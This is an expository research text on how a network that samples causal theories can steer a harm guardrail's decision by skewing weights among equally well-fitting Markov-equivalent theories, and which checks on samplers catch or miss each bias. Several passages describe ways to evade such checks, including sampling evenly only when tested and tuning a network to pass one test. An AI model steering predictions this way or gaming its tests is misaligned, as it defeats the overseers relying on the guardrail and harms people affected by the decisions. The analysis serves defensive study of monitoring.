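Under the forward theory, a person takes the supplement with probability 0.5, and then falls ill with probability 0.8 if they took it and 0.2 if they didn't. Under the reverse theory, a person falls ill with probability 0.5, and then takes the supplement with probability 0.8 if ill and 0.2 if well. Under both theories, 40% of people are ill and take the supplement, 40% are well and don't take it, 10% are ill and don't take it, and 10% are well and take it. The two theories therefore have the same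 likelihood on any set of passive records of $A$ and $B$.

A health agency is considering giving the supplement to everyone. The standard rule for predicting the effect with a causal model is to delete the factor that describes how the variable being set normally gets its value, and keep the other factors. Deleu's thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) states this rule for any number of variables. Under the forward theory, the deleted factor is $P(A)$, which leaves $P(B \mid A)$, so 80% of people fall ill. Under the reverse theory, the deleted factor is $P(A \mid B)$, which leaves $P(B)$, so 50% fall ill, the same as before.

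| Probability | Forward theory | Reverse theory |
|---|---|---|
| Illness in the whole population | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Illness among people who already take the supplement | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Illness among people who don't take it | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Illness if everyone receives the supplement | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Illness if nobody receives it | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Let $w$ be the weight of the forward theory in the average. The predicted probability of illness if everyone receives the supplement is

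$$0.8\,w + 0.5\,(1 - w) = 0.5 + 0.3\,w$$

If the two theories have equal priors, $w$ is one half and the honest prediction is 0.65. By favoring one theory, a network can shift the prediction by as much as 0.15, to 0.8 or 0.5. Neither theory predicts 0.65 itself. *Goal-Oriented Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design for Causal Learning* (2025) makes the same observation about causal questions in general: different graphs can imply different effects for the same action, so the posterior for the effect can have several peaks. The average alone doesn't reveal these peaks.

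Suppose the agency blocks any action with a predicted illness rate of 0.6 or above. It blocks the supplement program at the honest prediction of 0.65, and would do so for any $w$ of at least one third. If a network proposes the forward theory only 30% of the time, the prediction falls to 0.59 and the agency allows the program. The prediction has changed by only 0.06, but if the forward theory is true, the program raises the number of people who fall ill from 500 in every thousand to 800.

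For a threshold $t$ inside the range of a single class with two theories, the decision changes when the weight of the theory with the higher prediction crosses

$$w^* = \frac{t - \ell}{h - \ell}$$

With a threshold of 0.64, $w^*$ is about 0.47, and a slight preference for the reverse theory gets the program approved. With a threshold of 0.51, $w^*$ is about 0.03, and the network would have to leave out the forward theory almost entirely to get the program approved. A preference for the forward theory doesn't change the decision in either case, because the rule already blocks the program.

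Chance can have the same effect as a preference if the system averages only a few theories. With ten theories, the rule blocks the program only if at least four are copies of the forward theory. An unbiased sampler, which draws each theory half the time, draws three or fewer copies about 17% of the time. With a hundred theories, it draws too few to block the program less than once in a thousand times. But larger samples also make steering more reliable. For the network that draws the forward theory 30% of the time, the rule fails to block the program about 65% of the time with ten theories, 78% with a hundred and 99% with a thousand.

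Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem in their 2024 paper. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which member. Averaging their predictions gives each member an equal vote, so if that member is in a minority that predicts harm, the committee may approve a harmful action. They therefore bound the risk with a cautious theory instead of relying on the average. Their example takes the committee as given, but a proposal network also determines which theories are included.

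The figure of 0.65 assumes equal priors. Scientist AI's prior halves with every extra bit in a theory's length. If the forward theory were one bit longer than the reverse theory, its honest weight would be one third and the prediction would be exactly 0.6, which the rule still blocks. If it were two bits longer, its weight would be one fifth, the prediction would be 0.56, and a perfectly honest network would let the program through.

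Bengio and colleagues use a slightly different kind of threshold for the guardrail in the 2026 version of Scientist AI. The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm) with and without the action. The illness rate without the program is 0.5 under both theories, which gives log-odds of 0. A predicted rate of 0.6 gives log-odds of about 0.41. A guardrail that allowed the log-odds to increase by up to 0.4 would therefore change its decision at almost the same weight, one third.

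### Markov equivalence

The forward and reverse theories are the smallest example of Markov equivalent causal graphs. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence, and no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The graph implies that certain variables carry no information about each other once the values of certain others are known. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply exactly the same independencies, and all the graphs equivalent to one another form a Markov equivalence class.

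In 1990, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. The skeleton is the graph without its arrowheads, so it shows only which variables are directly connected. A v-structure is a pair of arrows that point to the same variable from two variables that aren't directly connected. V-structures leave a distinctive pattern in passive data. Suppose the supplement and an unrelated infection both cause the illness. In the whole population, people who take the supplement are as likely to have the infection as people who don't, but among ill people, those who never took the supplement are more likely to have it.

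*A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures* (Chickering, 2013) shows that reversing "covered" arrows one at a time can turn any graph in a class into any other. An arrow from $x$ to $y$ is covered if, apart from $x$ itself, the same variables have arrows into $x$ and $y$. Each such reversal produces an equivalent graph. Some arrows, which Chickering calls compelled, point the same way in every member of the class. A network that chooses within a class therefore cannot reverse compelled arrows, but it can reverse the others, provided that it creates no loop and adds or removes no v-structure.

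The usual scores for causal graphs give equivalent graphs the same value. A Bayesian score combines a graph's prior with its marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data averaged over all possible strengths of the influences. For the standard linear model, Li and colleagues write the marginal likelihood as a product with one factor for each variable $i$, whose direct causes in graph $G$ are $\pi_i$:

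$$p(D \mid G) = \prod_i \frac{p(D_{\pi_i \cup \{i\}})}{p(D_{\pi_i})}$$

Here $D_S$ means the data on the variables in the set $S$. For two variables, the graphs $A \to B$ and $B \to A$ give

$$p(D_A)\,\frac{p(D_{AB})}{p(D_A)} = p(D_{AB}) = p(D_B)\,\frac{p(D_{AB})}{p(D_B)}$$

so the direction of the arrow cancels. Chickering proves the same for several common scores that reward fit and penalize the number of parameters, since reversing a covered arrow leaves that number unchanged. As Li and colleagues note, equal marginal likelihoods give equal posteriors only if the priors are equal too. A prior that penalizes each arrow by the same amount can't break the tie, because equivalent graphs have the same number of arrows. A prior that contains knowledge about direction can.

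Equal scores are not a defect if the graphs only describe passively collected data. Chickering treats equivalent graphs as the same hypothesis, that the data come from one of a certain set of distributions, so reversing the arrow changes only the wording. If the graphs are read causally, they imply different results when someone acts, and the score does not reflect that difference.

Stronger assumptions can sometimes settle the direction. Deleu's thesis gives two known cases: nonlinear influences with added random noise, and linear influences in which every variable's noise has the same variance. Passive data can distinguish otherwise equivalent graphs if such an assumption is true, but may favor the wrong direction if it is false.

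Even giving every graph in a class an equal prior can also change a decision. Suppose the agency's records include visits to the doctor, $C$, which are related to the supplement only through the illness. Three equivalent graphs fit: $A \to B \to C$, $A \leftarrow B \to C$ and $A \leftarrow B \leftarrow C$. The supplement causes illness only in the first. If all three have the same prior, the weight of the claim that $A$ causes $B$ drops from one half to one third, and the predicted illness rate under the program falls from 0.65 to 0.6. If the records also include prescriptions, $D$, which are related to the other variables only through visits, four graphs fit and the claim's weight is one quarter. The prediction is then 0.575, which is low enough for the program to pass the rule.

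The extra records contained no evidence about whether the supplement is harmful. An agency official would object that doctor visits don't cause the illness and prescriptions don't cause the visits. Excluding graphs with those causal links restores the weight of one half. But a uniform prior over graphs doesn't exclude them, so a network that chose which variables its theories included could change the decision while sampling the resulting graphs in exactly the right proportions.

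### Networks that sample causal graphs

Researchers have already trained networks that face this choice. There are 29,281 possible causal graphs for five variables and about $10^{18}$ for ten, so programs can list them all only in small problems. Many standard methods search for a single graph that scores well. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, warn that such methods typically pick an arbitrary model when several explain the data equally well, which could lead to harmful outcomes. Their example is also a pair of correlated variables, where the causal arrow could point either way. If the agency used such a method, it would get a prediction of either 0.8 or 0.5, with no sign that the other was just as well supported.

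A network that samples many graphs can avoid this. Deleu, Góis and colleagues built one called DAG-GFlowNet in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022). A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph of arrows without loops. The network starts from a graph with no arrows, and at each step either adds one or stops. A filter rules out any arrow that would complete a loop. The reward for a finished graph is its prior times its marginal likelihood. Deleu and Bengio prove in *Generative Flow Networks* (2023) that if a GFlowNet's step probabilities satisfy certain balance conditions, it produces each object with probability proportional to its reward.

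For the supplement and the illness, the network can stop, add $A \to B$, or add $B \to A$ at the first step. With a thousand records, the graph without an arrow fits so badly that its reward is negligible. The other two graphs have equal rewards if their priors are equal, and the balance conditions then require the network to add each arrow equally often. If it added $A \to B$ only 30% of the time, it would violate the conditions, but every graph it produced would still fit the records as well as any other.

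Deleu and colleagues tested their network on simulated problems with five variables, using 20 different true graphs and 100 observations for each. The probabilities that the network gave to individual arrows correlated strongly with those from the exact posterior. This is relevant because the probability that an arrow points one way rather than the other depends on the shares within classes. However, the network could still be substantially wrong about a few arrows, and a decision may depend on just one.

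Deleu and colleagues also tested DAG-GFlowNet on 853 measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells. The network sampled several graphs from the same equivalence class, but this doesn't show that it sampled them in the right proportions. When they compared the sampled arrows with a published reference graph, DAG-GFlowNet scored 0.541 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the six other methods scored between 0.479 and 0.548. Markov equivalence may partly explain why the scores were near chance, though Deleu and colleagues caution that the reference graph may be incomplete.

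On a larger set of 5,400 measurements, which combined passive data with experiments on the cells, an exact calculation of the arrow probabilities scored 0.816 and DAG-GFlowNet scored 0.700. Both used the same kind of data, so the gap suggests that a real sampler trained only to match the posterior can still differ from it noticeably.

Later work has extended the method. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) uses a single GFlowNet to sample both a graph and the strengths of its influences. *Modeling GRNs with a Probabilistic Categorical Framework* (2025) proposes a group of GFlowNets for gene regulation. It estimates the probability that one gene regulates another as the fraction of sampled graphs that contain an arrow from the first gene to the second. A network that drew that arrow too often would directly raise this estimate.

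*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) addresses a known failure in which a sampler keeps returning to a few kinds of object and misses others that should get as much weight. Causal graphs are one of its test problems. If a sampler kept returning to the reverse theory and missed the others, the agency would get an answer of 0.5, the same answer it would get from a network that steered predictions toward approving the program.

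*Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses graphs from a trained GFlowNet as starting beliefs about the same proteins, then refines those beliefs with expert judgments. This gave better results than the method's original starting point. But any imbalance in the sampled graphs would become part of the starting beliefs, and the experts' judgments would have to correct it.

Any method that samples causal graphs must choose how to divide its samples among equivalent ones, whether or not it uses a GFlowNet. For example, *Amortized Causal Discovery with Prior-Fitted Networks* (2025) learns a distribution over graphs with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

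### When the choice does no harm

If every theory in a class gives the same answer to a question, the prediction range is zero and the network's shares within the class can't affect the prediction. This is true of every question about passive observations of the variables. For example, both theories give a probability of 0.8 that a patient already taking the supplement is ill, so a doctor would predict 0.8 whatever share the network gave each theory.

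Some questions about actions are safe too. When someone sets a variable $X$ to the value $x$, the rule of deleting a factor gives the probability of the other variables' values, $v$, as

$$P(v \mid \text{do}(X = x)) = \frac{P(v, x)}{P(x \mid \text{direct causes of } X)}$$

where "do" marks an action rather than an observation. Equivalent theories that fit the same distribution agree on the numerator, so they can disagree about the result only if they give $X$ different direct causes. If every arrow that touches $X$ is compelled, they all agree.

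For example, suppose some people received a voucher that made them more likely to take the supplement, but they were ill just as often as people without one. If the supplement caused the illness, people with vouchers should have been ill more often. The only graph that fits is a v-structure, with arrows from both the voucher and the illness to the supplement. Both arrows are compelled, so the prediction for the program is 0.5 regardless of how the network chooses among theories that fit equally well.

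Even if the theories disagree, the network cannot change a yes-or-no decision when the threshold is outside the range of predictions it can produce. A rule that blocks actions at 0.4 always blocks the supplement program, and one that blocks them at 0.9 never does. With several classes of theories, the relevant range is that of the overall prediction. Suppose the forward and reverse theories together have 60% of the posterior, and all the other theories predict an illness rate of 0.2. The network can then move the overall prediction only between 0.38 and 0.56, so it cannot reach a threshold of 0.6. If further data raise the pair's share to 80%, the range becomes 0.44 to 0.68, and the network can change the decision.

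A decision can have a threshold even if nobody has set one. Suppose the agency must choose between the supplement program and another program with a known illness rate of 0.62, and it picks the one with the lower predicted rate. If the network honestly predicts 0.65 for the supplement program, the agency picks the other program, but if the forward theory's weight falls below 0.4, it picks the supplement. Other decisions have no threshold. If an insurer sets premiums in proportion to the predicted illness rate, even a small shift in the network's shares changes what people pay.

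## What checks on a sampler detect and what they miss

A network can change a decision without proposing any theory that fits the data badly, so a tester has to examine the mix of theories as well as each theory. Several checks on a mix exist, though researchers developed many of them for samplers that don't propose theories. Which checks work depends on how the network favors a theory and whether the tester knows the right mix.

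### Four ways to favor a theory

In the supplement example, the forward theory (the supplement causes the illness) and the reverse theory (the illness leads people to take the supplement) should each get half the weight. A network gets the program approved if it lowers the forward theory's weight below a third.

The network can steer the prediction by never proposing the forward theory. It can also propose both theories in the wrong proportions, such as 30% forward and 70% reverse, which lowers the predicted illness rate from 0.65 to 0.59.

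An engineer might try to correct the proportions by discarding repeats and weighting each remaining theory by its prior times its likelihood. The weights would then no longer depend on how often the network proposes a theory, but they could still depend on how many ways it words that theory. If the network words the reverse theory in three ways and the system counts them as three theories with the same prior, the forward theory's weight falls to one quarter and the prediction to 0.575.

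The network can even sample perfectly and choose afterward. Suppose the system averages five theories. A batch of five honest draws falls below the agency's threshold if it contains at most one copy of the forward theory, which happens with probability

$$\frac{1 + 5}{2^5} \approx 0.19$$

If the network draws four such batches and reports the one with the fewest copies, the reported batch falls below the threshold with probability

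$$1 - \left(\tfrac{26}{32}\right)^4 \approx 0.56$$

Larger batches make this much harder. With a hundred theories in each batch, the network would need to draw about 1,900 batches to have the same chance.

A fit check misses all four biases, and they can all arise without the network having a goal. A network may use many wordings for a theory only because people have described it in many ways. An engineer who reruns the system whenever its answer looks alarming is also choosing among batches.

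### What the training loss of a GFlowNet shows

A GFlowNet's training loss depends on proportions as well as fit. Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, give the formula for a popular version called trajectory balance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{TB}(\tau) = \left(\log \frac{Z_\theta \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1})}{R(x) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)}\right)^2$$

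Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, the sequence of states $s_0, \dots, s_n$ through which the network builds an object $x$. $P_F$ is the probability of each building step, and $P_B$ is the probability of each reverse step, which takes the object apart. $R(x)$ is the reward, which for a theory is its prior times its likelihood. $Z_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the normalizing constant, the sum of the rewards of all possible objects. If the loss is zero on every trajectory, the network samples each object with probability proportional to its reward.

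The two-theory example makes the formula simple. The network builds each theory in one step, by adding one arrow, and there is only one way to take it apart. Both theories have the same reward, $r$. If the network samples a theory with probability $p$, the loss on that theory is

$$\left(\ln \frac{Z_\theta\, p}{r}\right)^2$$

An honest network has $p = 0.5$ for both theories and $Z_\theta = 2r$, so its loss is zero. Suppose instead that the network always proposes the reverse theory. With $p = 1$ and $Z_\theta = r$, the loss on that theory is also zero. The loss on the forward theory would be infinite, but the network never draws that theory, so training on its own samples never computes it. The only sign of the omission is that $Z_\theta$ is half of what it should be, an error of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, in its logarithm. This error is easy to find when there are only two rewards to add up,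 but in a real problem nobody knows the full sum. Adding up the rewards of known theories still gives a lower limit, and if that limit is greater than $Z_\theta$, the estimate is too low and the network may be neglecting some theories.

Wrong proportions leave a clearer trace. If the network samples the forward theory 30% of the time, no single value of $Z_\theta$ makes the loss zero on both theories. With the best value, the average loss on the network's own samples is

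$$0.3 \times 0.7 \times \left(\ln \frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^2 \approx 0.15$$

The loss can therefore miss a total bias even though it reveals a moderate one. A real network rarely assigns a theory exactly zero probability, but this hardly changes the result. If it proposed the forward theory once in a million draws, the loss on that draw would be about 190, but the average over all million draws would be about 0.0002.

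That one draw would produce a large correction, so training would end the omission if it ran long enough. Training also usually includes some random steps for exploration, and with two theories these would find the missing arrow almost immediately. Random steps help much less with theories that take many steps to build. If a theory requires four steps, each of which training takes only one time in a hundred, it appears about once in a hundred million trajectories.

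In 2023, Shen and colleagues measured how well GFlowNets matched their targets. They chose biological design problems small enough to list every possible object, and compared the rewards of the sampled objects with those that perfect sampling would give. The networks' average rewards started well below the target and approached it very slowly or never reached it, even over tens of thousands of training rounds. They also cite an earlier network that designed small molecules, for which the slope between the logarithm of the reward and the logarithm of the sampling probability was 0.58 instead of 1. At that slope, a molecule with ten times the reward is sampled only about four times as often. They concluded that many GFlowNets may sample low-reward objects too often without their users knowing.

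Their comparison would not detect a bias between equivalent theories because, as they point out, it uses only the distribution of rewards. In the supplement example, both theories have the same reward, so the average reward is the same whether the network proposes the forward theory half the time or never.

Newer networks still miss objects. In *Mixture of GFlowNets*, Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026) cite 2025 results from Dall'Antonia and colleagues to explain that the balance conditions can be "badly violated on undiscovered modes while the empirical loss looks converged". A mode is a region of high-reward objects. Larger batches help little, because every trajectory in a batch comes from the same network and so tends to end in the same places. In a problem modelled on plant breeding, with 1,024 best solutions, 64 networks that shared their training updates found 20% of them, 64 independent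 networks found 31%, and 64 networks that divided up the search found 39%. Even the best method missed most of the solutions, and these figures don't measure the proportions in which the networks sampled the ones they found. Younis and colleagues also warn that independently trained networks can settle on the same modes, so two networks that agree may both have missed something.

A tester can avoid some of this by supplying the theories. Holeczek, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) interviewed GFlowNet developers at Mila, the Quebec AI Institute, for *GFlowState*. The developers mostly tracked losses and rewards with standard software, which doesn't show how much of the space a network covers or whether its sampling probabilities match the rewards. One remedy is a validation set of reference objects with known rewards. The tester traces many routes backward from each finished object to estimate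 how likely the network is to produce it. If the validation set included the forward theory, the tester would find that the network almost never proposes it.

The statistic a tester uses to summarize the results can also hide bias. Holeczek and colleagues describe the correlation between log probability and log reward as a typical summary. This correlation is undefined for two theories with equal rewards, and over a large set it can be close to 1 even when every equivalence class is biased. Suppose the set consists of pairs of equivalent theories, the log rewards vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 5, and the network gives each pair the right total probability but splits it 30/70. The correlation is then above 0.99. To detect the bias, the tester has to compare the probabilities of the theories within each pair.

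The loss does not detect bias that comes from a theory having several wordings. GFlowNets can handle objects that the network can build in many ways. Shen and colleagues give the example of a string of $k$ letters, which has $2^{k-1}$ construction routes if the network can add letters at either end. The backward probabilities prevent these routes from inflating the string's share, but this correction applies only to routes that end in the same object. Two sentences that state the same theory are different objects with separate rewards. If the reverse theory has three wordings and the forward theory has one, each with reward $r$, a perfectly trained network proposes the forward theory a quarter of the time. Its loss is still zero and $Z_\theta = 4r$ is still correct, because the error is in the target.

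### Tests that compare slopes

Because the normalizing constant is so hard to calculate, statisticians often prefer tests that don't need it. Many use the score, the slope of the logarithm of a probability density. Multiplying a density by a constant doesn't change its score, so these tests work without the normalizing constant. They suit theories with adjustable numbers, such as the strength of a causal influence. But the score can also be insensitive to how probability is divided between separate groups of theories, so the tests can miss errors in that division.

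Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, show why. Suppose a density is a mixture of components $p_k(x)$. Its score is an average of the components' own scores, weighted by the probability that a point at $x$ came from each component:

$$\nabla \log p(x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\, \nabla \log p_k(x)$$

If the components are far apart, a point near one of them almost certainly came from it. That component's weight at the point is then nearly 1, so the score there nearly equals the component's score, whatever its share of the total probability. The shares affect the score only in the gap between components, where there are hardly any points to test.

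Wenliang and Kanagawa used two well-separated bell curves to show that the Fisher divergence can stay close to zero even when the weights on the curves are badly wrong. This divergence is half the average squared difference between two densities' scores, and it equals zero only if the densities are identical. Between an even mixture and one with 10% of its weight on the first curve, it was about 0.00000004. It rose only to about 0.0000008 when they reduced the first curve's share to 0.1%. Leaving out a curve entirely was nearly as hard to detect. When the samples came from one curve alone and the target had 99.9% of its weight on the other, the divergence was still under 0.000002.

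The kernel Stein discrepancy, a popular measure of whether samples match a target, has the same weakness because the Fisher divergence limits how large it can be. Wenliang and Kanagawa tried to fix this by adding noise to the samples and flattening the target to match. The modified measure responded more strongly to the proportions, but with 2,000 samples it still couldn't reliably identify an even split.

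The trajectory-balance loss detects wrong proportions better than a score does, because a score compares a point only with its immediate neighbors, while the loss uses one value of $Z_\theta$ for every object. This shared value lets the loss compare theories that have nothing in common, provided that the network samples both.

The problem can also arise with discrete objects, such as written theories. *Generalised Bayesian Inference for Discrete Intractable Likelihood* (2022) tests a version of the Fisher divergence for whole numbers on mixtures of two Poisson distributions. When the two distributions were well separated, the divergence was roughly constant across all mixing proportions. It identified the correct proportion only when they overlapped. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) shows that comparing second derivatives doesn't solve the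 problem, and that comparing how the densities change as noise is added may not either.

These results apply to training as well as testing. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) observes that score matching, which trains a model by comparing scores, can't distinguish between different weightings of fully separate components. It suggests sorting the data into clusters, fitting a model to each, and weighting the models by the number of samples in each cluster. This works if the samples come from the world, but it can't show whether a proposal network's samples are in the right proportions, because weights computed from those samples would reproduce the network's bias. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (2026) proves a related result for data that follow several straight-line relationships. If the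 amount of added noise stays fixed, the part of the training signal that would correct the mixing proportions vanishes as the lines move apart.

Varying the noise may help, because with enough noise even distant components overlap and their proportions affect the score again. Diffusion models learn scores at many noise levels, and *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) claims in its title that training gets the proportions right. *A Diffusive Classification Loss* is more cautious, because training averages over all noise levels, including those at which the components are separate. A network trained on scores may therefore have the right proportions, but a score-based test at low noise can't confirm it.

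### How many draws expose a bias

The most direct check is to count how often the network proposes each theory. How well this works depends on how far the network's proportions have to depart from the right ones to matter. Let $p(T)$ be the right share of theory $T$ within an equivalence class, and $q(T)$ its share of the network's proposals. The total variation distance between them is

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_T \left| q(T) - p(T) \right|$$

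This is the fraction of the network's proposals that would have to go to other theories to correct the mix. Let the predictions in the class run from $\ell$ to $h$. Moving a fraction $\delta$ of the weight can change the class average by at most $\delta\,(h - \ell)$, which happens when all of it moves from theories with the lowest prediction to theories with the highest, or the reverse. To shift a prediction by $d$, a network therefore needs

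$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{|d|}{h - \ell}$$

This limits how well a network can hide its steering. In the supplement example, the theories' predictions span a range of 0.3, so shifting the prediction from 0.65 to 0.59 requires a distance of at least 0.2, which is the distance between a 50/50 split and a 30/70 split. Getting the program approved requires a distance of more than one sixth. The limit is the same if the class contains a billion theories instead of two. It is weaker if the theories disagree more, since a range of 1 would allow the same shift at a distance of 0.06.

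When the tester knows the right shares, a distance of 0.2 is easy to detect. About 37 draws are enough to detect 30/70 sampling 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of flagging a network that samples correctly. This assumes that the tester is looking only for a bias towards the reverse theory. A test for bias in either direction needs about 47 draws.

Counting can also reveal that a network is choosing among correctly sampled batches, but only if the tester counts the theories the network reports. In the best-of-four example, the forward theory makes up about 28% of reported theories on average. A single batch of five is too small to show this bias, because correct sampling also commonly produces one copy or none. A test on the 30 theories in six reported batches would detect the bias almost nine times in ten at the same 5% risk. Drawing theories directly from the sampler would not reveal it,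 however many the tester drew, because the sampler's own split is exactly 50/50.

Rare biases are much harder to find. Suppose the network omits the forward theory on one question in a thousand and samples honestly on the rest. If the tester draws one theory for each question and pools the results, the forward theory's share is 49.95% instead of 50%. Detecting this difference takes about six million draws. If the network sampled 30/70 on the affected questions instead of omitting the theory, detection would take about 39 million.

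The tester needs far fewer draws if they ask each question repeatedly. With 15 draws per question, an honest network would omit the forward theory by chance on one question in 33,000. Testing about 1,600 questions this way gives an 80% chance of including an affected one, with a false-alarm risk of about 5%. That takes about 24,000 draws instead of six million. But if one question in a million is affected, rather than one in a thousand, the tester needs a thousand times as many questions.

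All these figures assume that the tester knows the right shares and can recognize which theory each proposal expresses. A tester who doesn't recognize that three wordings all express the reverse theory, and who expects each distinct wording to appear equally often, would find nothing wrong. If there are a huge number of theories, the tester may never see the same one twice.

### When every answer is valid

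Computer scientists already test samplers that draw solutions to Boolean formulas. A Boolean formula states conditions on a set of yes-or-no variables, and a solution is any assignment of values that satisfies all of them. Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Uniform Random Samplers*, give the example of JHipster, a software tool with 45 optional features and 26,256 valid combinations of them. Engineers may want to test a random sample of the combinations, so they need a sampler that returns each one equally often. Checking individual combinations can't show whether it does, because every combination it returns can be valid even if it hardly ever returns some of them. A biased network's theories can likewise all fit the data.

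The standard chi-squared test compares how often each solution is drawn with how often it is expected to be drawn. Zeyen and colleagues say that it needs at least five times as many draws as there are solutions, or about 131,000 for JHipster. Many formulas have far more solutions, and Chakraborty and Meel (2019), in *On Testing of Uniform Samplers*, used benchmarks with up to about $2^{90}$. They cite a proof that, for any test based on plain draws, the number of draws needed grows with the square root of the number of solutions. For their largest benchmarks, that is on the order of 35 trillion draws.

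Their own test, Barbarik, avoids this by making the problem smaller. It takes one solution from the sampler under test and one from a trusted uniform sampler. It then rewrites the formula so that only these two solutions remain, apart from differences in extra variables that don't affect them, and runs the sampler on the new formula many times. A uniform sampler returns each solution about half the time. If the sampler is biased, sooner or later the test picks one solution that the sampler returns too often and one that it returns too rarely, and the counts come out uneven.

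Chakraborty and Meel tried Barbarik on 101 formulas. It rejected two fast samplers, QuickSampler and SearchTreeSampler, on every formula after about 250 draws. It accepted UniGen2, which is proven to sample nearly uniformly, on every formula after 1,729,750 draws. In an earlier study, tens of thousands of draws per sampler weren't enough to distinguish the three.

Barbarik can accept a sampler with considerable bias. With the settings in this experiment, it accepts a sampler at least 90% of the time if each solution's probability is within 60% of the correct value. For two theories that should each have a share of 50%, this allows any split up to 20/80. A network that sampled the supplement theories 30/70, or even 20/80, would probably pass. At 20/80, its prediction would be 0.56, which gets the program approved. Barbarik is guaranteed to reject only at a total variation distance of 0.45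 or more. Tighter settings would fix this but would require more draws.

Theories should rarely get exactly equal weights. *On Testing of Samplers* (Meel, Pote and Chakraborty, 2020) extended the method to any weights for which the ratio between two solutions can be calculated. For two theories in the same equivalence class, that ratio is the ratio of their priors, so the tester doesn't need the normalizing constant. The new test, Barbarik2, rejected a weighted version of QuickSampler on 68 of 72 benchmarks and a weighted version of SearchTreeSampler on 62. It accepted a weighted version of UniGen on all 35 benchmarks that UniGen could handle.

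Barbarik2's guarantee in this experiment was even looser. It covered only samplers at a distance of 0.8 or more from the target, and a sampler that omits one of two equal theories is at a distance of only 0.5. But the rule Barbarik2 applies to each pair of solutions is much stricter than the guarantee. When the two solutions have equal weights, it rejects the sampler for returning its own solution more than about 58% of the time, so it would very probably detect a 30/70 split between two theories.

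To apply the method to a proposal network, a tester would show the network two theories and have it choose between them repeatedly. The test needs a trusted sampler that can produce the theory the network neglects. Meel and colleagues accept the need for a trusted sampler because it may be fast enough for occasional tests even if it is too slow for everyday use. Nobody has such a sampler for scientific theories, even a slow one. If the tester drew both theories from the network instead, a theory the network omits would never enter the comparison.

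The network might also behave differently when it has only two options. Barbarik's ability to reject biased samplers depends on the sampler treating two solutions the same way in the rewritten formula as in the original. Chakraborty and Meel called this the non-adversarial sampler assumption. Meel and colleagues renamed it subquery consistency, and say that nobody knows how to test it. Both tests randomize the rewriting to make it hard for a sampler to recognize. They have rejected samplers without guarantees, which suggests that the assumption often holds for ordinary software.

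The assumption that test results carry over to open questions is less plausible for a network that proposes theories. Such a network could game the test by sampling evenly whenever it is shown exactly two options. The assumption can also fail without any gaming. Suppose a network asked about a drug never generates the theory that the drug's by-products build up in the liver. Shown that theory beside its rival, it might rate both as equally good and choose each half the time. It would pass the test and still omit the theory the next time a doctor asked an open question.

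Zeyen and colleagues found that one test isn't enough even for ordinary samplers. They ran five tests on seven samplers, using up to 193 formulas for a single test. One test compared how many solutions had an even number of "yes" values with how many had an odd number. Three others checked how often each variable was "yes", how many variables were "yes" in each solution, and how many solutions appeared more than once. The fifth was the chi-squared test. Only UniGen3, a successor to UniGen2, passed all five. SPUR, which Chakraborty and Meel had used as their trusted uniform sampler, failed four.

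The developers of the sampler CMSGen adjusted the settings of an existing program until Barbarik's results satisfied them, but CMSGen failed all five of Zeyen and colleagues' tests. Barbarik's answers may still have been correct, because it tolerates large departures from uniformity, while the five tests look for any departure. The case shows that developers can tune a sampler to pass one test and leave biases that other tests detect. The same could happen if developers trained a proposal network until it passed a particular check.

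Each of the five tests also detects only biases that affect what it counts. The test of even and odd solutions would pass a sampler that only ever returned the same two solutions, if one were even, one were odd, and the formula had equal numbers of each. A tester who cares about one decision can choose a test that counts only what affects that decision. For the supplement program, it would be enough to check how often the sampled theories contain an arrow from the supplement to the illness, if someone knew the correct frequency.

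Other tests let the sampler complete a partly specified answer instead of choosing between two. *Tolerant Testing of High-Dimensional Samplers with Subcube Conditioning* (Kumar, Meel and Pote, 2023) uses this approach to decide whether two samplers are close or far apart, a task that takes exponentially many plain draws. *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (2023) describes a test whose number of draws grows only with the square of the number of variables. It applies to problems where fixing part of the answer leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. Building a causal graph one arrow at a time is similar. A tester could fix every arrow except the one between the supplement and the illness, and count how often the network adds it in each direction. But the result would describe the network's ordinary behavior only if the network completed a graph it was given the same way it completed one it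 had started itself.

### The biases and the checks compared

The table assumes that the theories belong to one equivalence class and have equal priors.

| Check | Omitting a theory | Wrong proportions | Several wordings | Choosing among honest batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit of each theory | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Distribution of sampled rewards | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
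| Trajectory-balance loss on the network's own draws | Misses | Detects | Misses | Misses |
| Sampling probabilities on a validation set | Detects if the set includes the theory | Detects if the tester compares equivalent theories | Detects only if the tester merges wordings | Misses |
| Score-based test | Misses if the theories are far apart | Misses if the theories are far apart | Misses if the theories are far apart | Misses if the theories are far apart |
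| Counts of reported theories, with known shares | Detects | Detects | Detects only if the tester merges wordings | Detects over several batches |
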